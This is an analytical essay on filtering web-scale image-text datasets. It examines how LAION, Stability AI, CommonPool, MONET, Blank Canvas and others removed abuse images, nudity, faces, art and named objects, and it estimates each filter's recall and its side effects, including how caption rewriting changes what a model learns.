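LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford audit confirmed. It did not open any of them, so it does not know how many led to abuse images or were dead. It describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images in LAION-5B, and argues that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong.

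The table gives reason to doubt that. The Canadian and British lists, which contain 16 million hashes from two major child-protection organisations, together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links that LAION removed. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, therefore came only from Thiel's list. Some of those may have been harmless, because Thiel's list included unconfirmed suspected images. Others may have been altered copies of known images, which PhotoDNA can recognise but an exact hash cannot. The 2,236 figure is therefore an upper bound only for exact copies of images on these lists. It leaves out altered copies that Thiel did not find and every image that was on nobody's list.

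To hide the 2,236 links among harmless ones, LAION also removed millions of other pairs. For the "research" version, it removed pairs that both scored above 0.95 and triggered a filter of keywords recommended by child-protection organisations. This removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the dataset. For the "research-safe" version, LAION also removed every pair that scored above 0.45, regardless of its caption, which raised the total to 176 million pairs, or 3%.

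LAION chose 0.95 because the vast majority of the matches scored above 0.99 and, it states, none scored below 0.95. However, its log of the clean-up includes 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores. LAION removed those by their hashes, but a similar image missing from the lists could have survived in the "research" version.

LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot keep abuse images out of a web-scale dataset, and recommended that other developers obtain hash lists too. It did not try to remove ordinary pictures of children. When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal children's private information, LAION removed those links individually.

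### The threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI used LAION's score to filter the training data for its Stable Diffusion 2.0 model in November 2022. According to the model card, it kept only images that scored below 0.1. This threshold is very strict because it discards even images rated 90% likely to be harmless.

The Register mentions "widespread dissatisfaction" with version 2.0, and people who wanted explicit pictures kept using version 1.5. Others complained about ordinary pictures of people. When Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later, it acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data and that users had to work harder to generate pictures of people. The classifier had probably given many portraits, swimsuit photographs and fashion pictures scores that were low but above 0.1. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder,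 so the filter may not have been responsible for everything users missed.

Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further, mostly with a threshold of 0.98. This let the portraits back in, along with any pornography that scored below 0.98. The new threshold would still have removed most of the abuse images that LAION later identified, since these generally scored above 0.99. The same score can therefore work well for the most extreme images but poorly for milder ones, because the scores of nudity and ordinary photographs of people overlap.

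Even the strict threshold did not prevent explicit output. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of Stable Diffusion on a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0, the filtered model. The two versions differed in more than their training data, so filtering may not explain the whole drop.

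A year after releasing version 2.0, Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero (2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*) that its filters "remove unsafe content from reaching the models". The 417 images make it doubtful that the filters removed all of it. The model could have learned nudity from explicit images that scored below 0.1, from paintings and medical pictures, or by combining other things in its training data, and only controlled training runs could separate these causes.

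### Face blurring in CommonPool

Developers can also hide part of an image. For DataComp, a competition to find the best way of filtering training data, the organisers built CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and used software to detect and blur the faces in it. Blurring keeps the rest of the picture, but like deletion it depends on a detector, and any face the detector misses stays recognisable.

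In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited about 0.1% of CommonPool. In the part they checked for faces, they confirmed more than 800 that the blurring software had missed. From this, they estimated that about 102 million unblurred faces remained in the full dataset, or roughly one for every 125 image-text pairs. This estimate alone doesn't give the software's recall, which also depends on how many faces it blurred. If it had blurred two billion, for example, 102 million misses would mean a recall of 95%.

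Even perfect face blurring would have left much of the personal data in place. Hong and colleagues also found passports, credit cards, birth certificates and job applications. A passport with a blurred face still identifies its holder if the name and number are readable. CommonPool's creators had not searched for recognisable strings such as email addresses and US Social Security numbers, so these remained in the dataset.

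This audit could estimate a total for the whole collection because faces are common enough to appear in a sample. Thiel had to search the most suspicious parts of LAION-5B to find anything, so the Stanford count cannot be scaled up in the same way.

### MONET's three detectors

By 2026, developers could start from Re-LAION and add newer detectors. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs with captions rewritten by several models. The team started with 2.9 billion pairs from LAION-5B and other collections and discarded most of them for low resolution or poor visual quality. The safety filters then checked the remaining pairs and some computer-generated images, 121.1 million in total.

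The team first removed 1.29 million images that came from LAION but were missing from the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION. It then ran three detectors for sexual content on the rest, two of them public (Falcon and Bumble) and one the company's own. It removed any image flagged by at least one detector, which took out another 1.19 million images, or about 1% of those remaining. Some of these came from collections that had never gone through LAION's filter, so the count does not measure how many unsafe images Re-LAION still contained.

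Aubin and colleagues accepted that the union rule would remove some harmless images. Among the examples they examined just above Bumble's threshold, they found that many were only mildly unsafe or even safe, and typically showed nude sculptures and paintings. Falcon also flagged many images that were not clearly unsafe, and because it outputs only yes or no, the team could not make it more lenient by moving a threshold. They do not report an estimate of how many of the 1.19 million removals were mistakes.

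To check for images the filters had missed, Aubin and colleagues took a small set of sexual images and used DINOv2, a Meta model that converts images into lists of numbers, to find the 100 nearest neighbours among the images they had kept. People looked at these neighbours and found nothing harmful. The team concludes that this supports the view that the filters work, but acknowledges that no filter is guaranteed to catch everything.

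The result is weak evidence of high recall. A nearest-neighbour search finds images that resemble the starting set, and the detectors were most likely to have caught those already. If the starting set consisted of photographs, the search could easily miss explicit drawings. It could also miss a picture in which only a small area is explicit, because the picture's neighbours depend mostly on the rest of the scene. OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3 had particular trouble with such images.

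The audit also cannot be used to estimate how many unsafe images remain, because the neighbours are not a random sample. Even if 100 randomly chosen images included nothing harmful, the rate could still be 3%, or more than 3.5 million of the 118.6 million images that passed the safety filters, though the true number may be far lower.

Thiel used almost the same technique to better effect, because the aim was to find abuse images rather than to show there were none. The 88 matches among the neighbours in one segment proved that LAION's screening had failed. Finding no matches would not have ruled out abuse images in the rest of the dataset.

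### Unintended removal of text

A filter can also remove images of a concept that nobody wanted to filter out. MONET's search for near-duplicates, for example, treated two bar charts as copies because they shared a design, although their titles and data differed. It also matched two different quotations printed beside the same portrait. Aubin and colleagues note that such images would have helped a generator learn to draw text.

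An experiment with a different filter suggests how large this kind of loss can be. MOSS-Image is an image generator designed to draw posters, diagrams and other pictures with a lot of text. While planning its training, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, tested whether stricter filtering would improve the data. They started with 1.18 billion images from Re-LAION, from which they had already removed duplicates, and trained one small generator on all of them. They trained another with the same design on only the images that met all these conditions:

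- width and height of at least 192 pixels;
- a width-to-height ratio of at least 0.33 and below 3;
- entropy, a measure of how varied an image's pixels are, of at least 4;
- brightness of at least 0.1 and below 0.9, and saturation below 0.8;
- watermarks covering less than a tenth of the image;
- a "natural score" of at least 0.2.

An image with no value recorded for one of these properties passed that check. The filter kept 513 million images, or 43% of the total. After 1.6 million training steps, the two models scored as follows:

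| Test | All images | Filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench (following detailed prompts) | 82.420 | 82.411 |
| GenEval (objects, colours and positions) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG (average of five scores) | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| Text score within OneIG | 0.524 | 0.118 |

The text score fell by more than three quarters. Text is one of the five scores in the OneIG average, and its fall accounts for about nine tenths of the drop in that average. The DPG-Bench score, which measures performance on detailed prompts, hardly changed, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the filter's harm.

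None of the conditions is specifically about text, but several could have removed images containing it. A page of black letters on white paper is very bright and has little pixel variety. Posters often use strongly saturated colours, and a watermark detector may mistake a large caption for a watermark. The "natural score" may also have favoured photographs over designed graphics. Xu and colleagues applied all the conditions together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one was responsible. They also trained only one model on each dataset.

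The smaller number of images could also have contributed. Both models processed about 1.6 billion training examples, so the model trained on filtered data saw each image about three times on average, while the other model saw each image once or twice. But less variety overall would probably have lowered the other scores more, so the loss of images containing text is the more likely explanation.

Aubin and colleagues found that a model trained on MONET did better on three tests than one trained on the same number of random images from the original collections. But MONET differed from the random images in resolution, visual quality, duplicates and safety, so this result does not show that each filter was useful. The tests covered objects, agreement with the prompt and visual appeal, so a model could do well on all three while getting worse at drawing text.

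Xu and colleagues dropped the additional filter for the final MOSS-Image model. They kept images with watermarks, blurry faces and compression artefacts, and wrote captions that described these flaws so that the model could learn to associate them with words. They did not extend this approach to sexual content, and their images from Re-LAION had already gone through that dataset's filter for unsafe material.

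## Art and named objects removed for experiments

Filters built for experiments often have to be stricter than filters for commercial models, because a few leftover images can spoil the result.

### The Blank Canvas dataset

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025) asked in *Opt-In Art* whether an image generator has to see many paintings before it can imitate a painter. To find out, they needed a generator trained only on photographs. They started with SA-1B because its roughly 11 million images came from cameras and were not supposed to include artworks. But photographs often show art, such as a sculpture in a park or a tapestry on a wall.

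The first stage of the filter searched captions for 37 keywords, including "painting", "artwork", "sculptures", "logo" and "cubism". The captions were written by LLaVA, a vision-language model that can leave out a picture on the wall or mention one that isn't there. In the second stage, CLIP compared each image with 30 phrases, such as "drawing", "tapestry" and "installation art", and the filter removed images that scored too high. Either stage could remove an image-text pair, so the filter followed the union rule.

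Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) chose the CLIP thresholds by eye, according to an earlier version of *Opt-In Art*. They sorted sample images by their score for each phrase and looked for the point where art stopped appearing. For "painting" they chose 17, which would be a similarity of 0.17 if they used the common scale of 0 to 100. They wanted a threshold strict enough to remove even a photograph of a man painting.

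The keywords removed 4.7% of the pairs and CLIP removed 16.7%. That left 9.12 million pairs, or 9.11 million after the team set some aside for testing. They named the result the Blank Canvas dataset.

### The audit of 10,000 images

One of the researchers looked through 10,000 random images from SA-1B and 10,000 from the filtered dataset, and sorted any art into categories. Art appeared in 315 of the unfiltered images and 71 of the filtered ones. The table shows the categories that had at least eight images before filtering. Its last column gives a rough estimate of recall, based on the assumption that the filter removed a fifth of all images.

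| | Before filtering | After filtering | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sculptures | 120 | 38 | 75% |
| Stamps | 71 | 0 | 100% |
| Paintings | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| Logos | 36 | 12 | 73% |
| Digital art | 14 | 1 | 94% |
| Installation art | 12 | 12 | 20% |
| Drawings | 8 | 3 | 70% |
| All art | 315 | 71 | 82% |

Comparing 315 with 71 directly would understate the filter's recall, because the second sample came from a smaller dataset. The shares removed by the two stages add up to 21.4%, or somewhat less if some images failed both, so a fifth is a reasonable round figure. Of every 10,000 original images, the filter then kept 8,000, and 0.71% of those is 57 images with art. The other counts follow from this:

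| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows art | 258 | 57 | 315 |
| Does not show art | 1,742 | 7,943 | 9,685 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is therefore 258/315, or about 82%, and precision is 258/2,000, or about 13%. Sampling error in the two samples alone could put the true recall anywhere from about 77% to 86%. Across the whole collection, the filter discarded nearly two million photographs without art and kept about 65,000 images that contain it.

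Those leftovers matter less than one might expect from their number, because Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to remove paintings and found none in a sample of 10,000 images from the filtered dataset. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the dataset could still be paintings, or about 2,700 images. SA-1B probably contained about 40,000 paintings before filtering.

The filter did worst on installation art, removing about a fifth of these images, the same share that random deletion would have removed. Twelve images are too few for a reliable estimate, but there is no sign that having "installation" on one list and "installation art" on the other helped.

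Ren and colleagues also ran their filter on 10 million images from the collection used in the last stage of training Stable Diffusion 1.4. It flagged 32.9% of them, from which they infer that the full collection of 582 million contained over 191 million images with art. That figure treats every flag as correct. If the filter made errors at the same rates as on SA-1B, it caught 82% of the art and wrongly flagged 18% of everything else. The true share of art, p, would then satisfy

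0.82p + 0.18(1 − p) = 0.329

This gives a p of about 23%, or 135 million images. The error rates on web images may well differ, so this is only a rough correction.

### Words that mean too much or too little

Several words on the caption list have common meanings unrelated to art. An "installation" may be a row of solar panels, and "abstract" may describe the pattern on a carpet. "Stamp" can mean a postage stamp, a rubber stamp or the mark in a passport. For CLIP, the team used the clearer phrases "installation art" and "abstract art", but they left "installation" and "abstract" on the caption list. The published figures don't show how many photographs each word removed. The number of stamps fell from 71 to zero, so "stamp" at least seems to have worked, although CLIP may have removed most of them.

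Other words on the list conflict with the team's definition of art. The team decided to keep images of architecture, however ornate, but the list includes "baroque", "rococo" and "art deco". In captions for street photographs, these words probably describe buildings more often than paintings.

The list also omits "statue", although it includes "sculpture". "Statue" may be the more natural word for a bronze general on a horse, and sculptures made up more than half of the art that remained. The list omits "mural", "graffiti" and "cartoon" too. The singular "drawing" is also missing, perhaps because captions often describe something as "drawing attention".

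The auditor's categories left room for judgment. A careful search of 10,000 photographs of streets, shops and cars would surely find more than 36 with a logo, so the auditor probably counted only prominent ones. An auditor who applied the categories more broadly would have found more art in both samples, which could have raised or lowered the estimated recall.

### Keeping art out of the rest of the model

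Besides filtering the pairs, the team had to avoid building their generator from parts that had already learned from art. Their design follows Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has three main parts. An autoencoder compresses images into smaller grids of numbers and turns them back into images. A second network, the U-Net, creates new grids based on the prompt, which a text encoder converts into numbers the U-Net can use.

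An autoencoder trained on paintings has learned to reproduce brushstrokes and flat areas of colour, but developers often reuse a finished one because it doesn't process prompts and seems harmless. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a new autoencoder on about 104,000 images from SA-1B and 115,000 from COCO, another photograph collection, which they had put through the same filter. Filtering reduced the share of images with art from 1.06% to 0.12% in samples of 5,000 COCO images, so about 140 of the 115,000 may still have contained some. They also trained the U-Net from scratch.

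The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, which was trained to match captions to images, so the numbers it produces for "van Gogh" may carry information about what the paintings look like. CLIP brought face-like shapes back to GLIDE (filtered) in much the same way. The team replaced this encoder with BERT, a language model that was trained only on text and so could have learned about van Gogh's swirling skies only from written descriptions.

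The team then tested whether the model had learned anything about art despite the filtering. When they asked for famous paintings by name, it produced pictures with no recognisable artistic style. This is weak evidence, because a model could be able to produce a style without associating it with the painter's name. They also tried textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and searches for an invented word that makes it produce a given style. This worked for van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the Blank Canvas model. That is stronger evidence, though it would be more convincing if the team had also shown that textual inversion worked in the Blank Canvas model for something it could already produce, such as a particular kind of barn.

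Images made by other AI models can also bring art back into a dataset. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023), which describes two ways for a model to develop painting styles without learning from human art, warns that pictures from other generators can carry human styles from those generators' training data. A dataset without art would have to exclude these pictures too, even the ones that look like photographs.

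### What a few paintings taught the model

Ren and colleagues next tried to teach their model the styles of 17 artists, including van Gogh, Picasso and Lichtenstein. They used 9 to 50 paintings by each artist, 22 on average. For each artist, they used a method called LoRA to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

Image generators of this kind learn by predicting the noise that someone has added to a picture. The adapter had two goals. Given a noisy painting and a caption ending in "in the style of V* art", where V* is an invented word, it had to predict the noise correctly. Given the same painting and the caption without that ending, it had to make the same prediction as the original model. In symbols, the training minimises

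‖ε′(X, C*) − ε‖² + w‖ε′(X, C) − ε₀(X, C)‖²

X is the noisy painting, C the plain caption, C* the caption with the ending, ε the noise, ε′ the adapted model's prediction and ε₀ the original model's. The team set the weight w to 50. The second term trains the model to keep the style separate from the subject, so that ordinary prompts still produce photographs. Without it, an automatic measure of how closely the results matched the artist's style fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

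The team showed people three works by an artist and asked which of two other pictures was closer in style. After removing unreliable participants, they had 2,242 answers from 42 people. In 76.2% of comparisons, people chose the Blank Canvas model with its adapter over Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The comparison is fairer when both models have an adapter. With that setup, people chose the Blank Canvas model 52.6% of the time in a test on restyling existing photographs, which is close to a tie.

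Training on art still helped in other ways. StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training, beat the Blank Canvas adapter when used on Stable Diffusion 1.4. People chose the adapter only 31.5% of the time. On the Blank Canvas model, StyleAligned's style score dropped from 0.47 to 0.22. A model trained on plenty of art can apparently imitate a style from an example, while one trained on photographs must first be trained on that style.

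Ren and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch, one on 100,000 unfiltered pairs and one on 100,000 filtered pairs. With the adapters added, the models' style scores were 0.32 and 0.35, so filtering did not hurt. But SA-1B had little art to remove. The unfiltered set probably contained about 360 paintings, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a collection with many millions of artworks would add.

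Leftover art could still explain part of the main result. The model may have learned something about artistic form from the sculptures and logos, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographers make artistic choices too. But sculptures are unlikely to have taught it Lichtenstein's comic-book style, and the audit found no paintings. Most of what the model learned probably came from the 22 paintings and the photographs.

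### Consent after filtering

The name "Opt-In Art" refers to a possible arrangement in which a company would train its generator on photographs and add an artist's style only if the artist agreed to supply examples. The experiment suggests that this is technically possible, at least for imitating one artist at a time.

It also shows why the arrangement would not protect an artist who refused. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can download a couple of dozen paintings and train an adapter without asking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles. Their own experiment is an example, since they took the 17 artists' paintings from WikiArt, an online collection, and van Gogh was not alive to opt in.

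The researchers got permission from one artist, Alan Kenny, and trained an adapter on 11 of his works. Kenny found the compositions of the generated images weak, but he recognised his way of shading landscapes and shapes and thought that people who knew his work would too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

Filtering protects artists more when a company keeps the model on its own servers and controls who can fine-tune it. Even then, filtering prevents imitation only if the company also stops users from supplying someone else's paintings as examples.

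### Zebras, bananas and toothbrushes

Ren and colleagues had to keep art out of the training data for every part of their model that handled images. Gideoni and colleagues needed an image component that could recognise zebras and a language component that had learned the word, and only had to keep zebras out of the pairs that connected the two.

LLaVA-1.5, the team's large model, normally uses an image component from CLIP, which has already learned to connect images with words. Using it would have invalidated the test however well the team filtered the image-text pairs. They replaced it with a network trained only to sort images into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This network had learned to tell zebras from other animals without processing any captions.

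For the small models, the team removed zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. For the large models, they added ten more objects to the list, including violins, tractors, flamingos and volcanoes. They chose simple objects with few or no synonyms, which made the keyword search easier than a search for art or children. To avoid losing too much data, they trained three large models and removed five objects from each one's training data. The name search and the CLIP threshold together never removed more than 9% of a dataset.

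They then tested each model on about 100 images of each missing object:

| | Objects removed | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches text to images | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Large model that writes captions | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The large model described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe. It evidently detected the stripes and had the vocabulary to describe them, but it did not connect the animal with the word "zebra".

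Its score of 21.5% is still much higher than the small models' scores, possibly because it was guessing from context. A long description of a bathroom may mention a toothbrush whether or not there is one. To check this, the team asked only for the main object and limited the answer to a few words. The score was still 19.6%, so guessing explains little of it.

Another possible reason is that the filter missed some images. The team had already seen how much the large model learned from about 20 "tooth brush" pairs, and they had to add "volcanic" to the search for volcanoes. In the final version, the model recognised pizzas far more often than any other missing object, and the team could not rule out that some pizza pairs remained. When they lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.25 to 0.2, scores fell by about half. The stricter filter may have caught images that the first one missed, but losing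 more images of similar things, such as pies and horses, might also have made the missing objects harder to recognise. Removing the same number of unrelated images would have helped separate the two explanations.

Leaks do not undermine the main finding, because they would make the models look better at recognising missing objects than they are. Without leaks, the gap between 21.5% and 87.3% would probably be wider. Leaks are a bigger problem for Ren and colleagues, who report that a model can learn styles without having seen art, because any art left in the data could also explain the model's success.

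### Separating photographs from renditions

CLIP's training data included many sketches and paintings, which may explain why it is good at recognising objects in them. Many researchers had instead taken this ability as a sign that CLIP could apply what it had learned from photographs to unfamiliar kinds of images. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained new CLIP models without sketches and paintings to see how much of the ability would remain.

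An earlier study with the same lead author had taken a collection of 200 million pairs from LAION and removed about 12 million images that closely resembled those in the standard tests. This left most of the category in place. When the team later examined the remaining images, at least 6.4% of them, or nearly 12 million, were still sketches, paintings and similar pictures.

For the new study, the team labelled 19,000 random images from the same 200 million. They called an image natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and very realistic computer graphics do, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in a cartoon or sketch. They labelled collages, images of text and other unclear cases "ambiguous". These definitions suit a study of how models recognise objects, but they would not have suited Ren and colleagues, because they class a photograph of a shoe with a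 famous logo as natural, and the Blank Canvas audit counted logos as art.

One researcher did all the labelling, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour, with a rough classifier suggesting labels. Two others relabelled 3,000 images as a check. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images a classifier selected as natural, or as renditions, belonged to that group in a validation set. They then chose the classifiers that found the most images at that precision. These found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions.

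Precision and recall here describe the images the team wanted to keep, while elsewhere they describe the images a filter removes. The validation set had 1,000 natural images and 2,000 others. The classifier kept about 410 of the natural images and 8 of the others. As a filter for removing non-natural images, it therefore had a recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 59%. On a separate test set, its recall was about 98.8% and its false positive rate was 56%.

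From the 200 million pairs, the team selected 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They discarded the remaining 64%, much of which was ordinary photographs. At its normal threshold, the method labelled 61% of the collection as natural, more than twice the share the team kept in LAION-Natural.

An experimenter can accept such losses because the experiment compares two models, but a company that wants the best possible model has no such reason to accept them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one model on LAION-Natural and another on 57 million random pairs from the same 200 million, so both had the same amount of data. Matching the amount of data doesn't correct for renditions left in LAION-Natural, because they give the first model some of the experience that the experiment is supposed to withhold.

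Discarding uncertain images can also bias the data towards typical, easily recognised photographs. This does not seem to have hurt performance here, since the model trained on LAION-Natural did about as well on photographs as the one trained on random pairs.

The tests needed filtering too. In a sample of 1,000 images from a standard test of paintings, 101 turned out to be natural images. The team removed such images and measured how often the models named the main object correctly:

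| Training data (57 million pairs each) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random pairs | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pairs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP trained without renditions recognised fewer than half as many renditions as CLIP trained with them. The model trained without renditions scored 22.0% on the original tests, so the stray photographs in those tests had made it look better at recognising renditions than it was. The result held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million image-text pairs.

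At a precision of 95% to 98%, LAION-Natural would also contain one to three million images that are not natural, although many of these are probably ambiguous rather than clear renditions. The number may be lower, because natural images are more common in LAION than in the sets used to measure precision. Some of the 17.8% may come from these leftover renditions. If so, the true effect of removing the concept is larger than the measured one, as in the zebra experiment.

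Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions back in stages. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. This fits what Ren and colleagues found when they taught a model trained on photographs to paint. In both studies, training only on photographs left a clear weakness, but it also gave the models much of what they needed to learn the missing concept from a few examples.

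## Captions rewritten by a model

Most developers who rewrite captions want better text to train on. Some want a second text to search for the concept, because the web caption may not mention it. The Blank Canvas team, for example, searched for art in captions that a model had written from the images. Rewriting can also remove a name or term from the text while the image stays in the dataset. Only the search removes images, so the three uses have very different effects on what a model learns about the concept.

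### One painting, three uses

MONET contains a painting whose web caption, "Stormy Seas off the West Coast", would not match a keyword list for art. Aubin and colleagues print the captions that four image-captioning models wrote for it. Florence-2, which writes short captions, described "a black and white painting of a stormy sky". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3 also used the word "painting". ShareGPT4V did not, but its caption includes "loose brushstrokes" and "artwork".

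An image generator trained on these captions learns to connect the picture with the word "painting" as well as with the sea, so the new text makes it better at producing the concept.

If a developer wants to remove art and searches the captions for "painting", the search finds the picture if its caption came from Florence-2, Gemini or InternVL3, but not if it came from ShareGPT4V. If the list also includes "artwork", as it did for Blank Canvas, all four captions match. If the caption had been only "dark clouds over a rough sea", no art keyword would have matched and the painting would have stayed in the training data.

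A developer could also choose that last caption on purpose, to keep the term "painting" out of the text. The brushstrokes would still be in the image, so the generator would still learn to draw them. Without a label for them, it might associate them with the sea and sometimes produce a painting of a stormy sea when a user wanted a photograph. Someone could probably recover the style later with a few examples or by textual inversion. That method failed on the Blank Canvas model, but the paintings themselves had been removed from that model's training data.

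### Better text to train on

DALL·E 3 is an early example of large-scale caption rewriting. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues list what people leave out when they caption an image: the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, colours, sizes, and any visible text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes this reporting bias to people's habit of being informative but brief. Other web captions had little to do with the image, such as the advertisement "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" beside a photograph of a bathtub.

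OpenAI's first captioner also tended to leave out details. The team trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that also covered the background, the style and any visible text. They then trained several image generators on different mixtures of rewritten and original captions. Of the mixtures they compared in full (80%, 90% and 95% rewritten), the 95% mixture gave the best match between prompts and images. A generator trained on 65% rewritten captions did so much worse that they dropped it midway.

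DALL·E 3's training captions were 95% rewritten and 5% original. The team kept some originals because a generator can adapt too closely to a captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a", and then work less well with prompts that people write.

MONET's developers tried to solve the same problem by using several captioners. Aubin and colleagues tested the idea by captioning the ImageNet collection with four models and training one generator on each set of captions, plus a fifth on a random mixture. They measured FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. The generator trained on ShareGPT4V's long captions scored 5.2, those trained on the other three models' captions scored 7.3 to 7.5, and the one trained on the mixture had the worst score, 8.0.

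The team chose the mixture because it scored higher on a measure of how well the images matched their prompts. However, the test prompts came equally from all four captioners, which favoured a generator trained on all four styles. *How to Train your Text‑to‑Image Model* (2025) found that detailed captions helped generators follow prompts but often made the images less varied and less visually appealing. Captions of random length avoided most of this loss.

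For the final dataset, Aubin and colleagues kept Florence-2 for short captions and three models for long ones. When they asked people to compare pairs of captions for the same image, people preferred the long captions from Gemini and InternVL3 to both Florence-2's captions and the original web captions. The raters were told to consider accuracy, invented details and completeness together, so the ranking does not show how often any model left out a person or a painting.

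Better captions may also increase the harm from images that a filter has missed. A rewritten caption will often name the concept when the web caption may not have, so the model could learn more about the concept from the same missed images.

### Removing the name and keeping the image

Captioning models often leave out proper names. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on about 67 million Creative Commons images to avoid the copyright questions around web data. Only 31% of the images had alt text, and it was often just a title or a web address, so the team used a model called BLIP-2 to caption every image. BLIP-2 captioned a picture of Snoopy "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". Given that caption, a CommonCanvas generator drew a dog that fitted the description but did not look like Snoopy.

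The team also prompted models for pictures of Elsa from the film *Frozen*. Stable Diffusion 2 drew her recognisably, but a CommonCanvas model did not. This is weak evidence that removing a name works, because the Creative Commons images may have included few pictures of Elsa. A proper test would be to train two generators on the same images, with the name in only one set of captions.

Mixing in original captions, as OpenAI did, restores some of the names. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures of Snoopy and only their web captions name him. If each training step picks the web caption with a probability of 5%, a generator will train on about 50,000 of the pictures with his name attached in one pass through the data. After twenty passes, it will have trained on about 64% of the million pictures with his name attached at least once.

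Some developers deliberately keep the names. Peng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *ROVI*, built a dataset of a million images in which every visible object has a label and a box around it. Their captioner described one photograph as three men in blazers holding medals, while the web caption named three Olympic riders. For another, only the web caption contained the words "Gypsy caravan". The team gave both texts to a language model to preserve both kinds of information. A developer who wants to remove images of a named person or character should search the web caption, because the rewritten one may omit the name.

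Anyone who has the images can caption them again. MONET includes 11 million images from the CommonCanvas collection, with new captions from its own four captioners. One of these new captions could name a character that BLIP-2 described only as a cartoon dog.

Some generators learn mostly without captions. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 220 million training samples, more than 90% of which are images without captions. For these, the generator receives numbers that an already trained vision-language model computes from parts of the image, and it learns to fill in the rest of the image. Removing a term from the captions would therefore change fewer than 22 million samples.

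Rewriting captions might not break the link between the term and the images, because the same vision-language model also processes users' prompts and may have learned the term from other data. The team did not test whether the generator could draw things never named in its training captions.

### What a search of the new captions misses

Rewritten captions name many more of the objects in an image, which gives a text filter more to match. Peng and colleagues compared web captions with a captioner's descriptions on 5,000 images, using a detector that looks only for objects named in the text it receives. It found an average of 0.72 kinds of object per image with the web captions and 7.67 with the descriptions, counting only those that a second model confirmed. One photograph of a bearded hiker had the web caption "10 Hour Package". A keyword filter that removes images of people would have kept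 the photograph based on that caption, but the new description mentions "a man with a beard".

The comparison does not measure a filter's recall, because nobody counted the objects that both texts left out. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a picture captioned "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". The caption is correct, but the picture also contains a spiral-bound notebook. A filter for notebooks would miss the picture, and someone reading the caption would have no reason to suspect an omission.

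Rewritten captions can also omit people. MONET includes a family photograph with the web caption "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on". All four captioners mentioned the baby, so a filter for children would have caught the image. Only Gemini's caption clearly mentioned the brother. If the captioners made the same omission in a picture without a baby, most of their captions would not show that a child was present. None of the four mentioned that the baby was nursing, which might matter to a filter for nudity.

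A developer with several captions per image can apply the union rule to them. In the family photograph, Gemini's caption would make up for the omissions in the other three, but captioners probably tend to miss the same small or half-hidden people.

Some captions omit things because of how developers prepare the images. To save computation, Gokaslan and colleagues gave BLIP-2 only the centre of each image, at no more than 512 by 512 pixels, and later trained on the high-resolution originals. If the crops were square, they left out a third of an ordinary 3:2 photograph. A child standing at the edge could then appear in the training image but not in the crop that BLIP-2 captioned.

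OpenAI's captioner for DALL·E 3 worked from CLIP's embedding of each image rather than the full image, so a keyword search of its captions would probably miss many of the images that a CLIP-based filter misses.

Commercial captioners may also decline to describe a sexual or violent image and return an apology instead. The apology contains no listed word, so a simple keyword filter would keep an image it was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues discard refusals, along with incomplete and endlessly repeating captions, which keeps them out of the training text but also removes the images from the captioned data. A developer filtering for a concept could also send every refused image to an image detector, since a refusal may be a sign of the concept.

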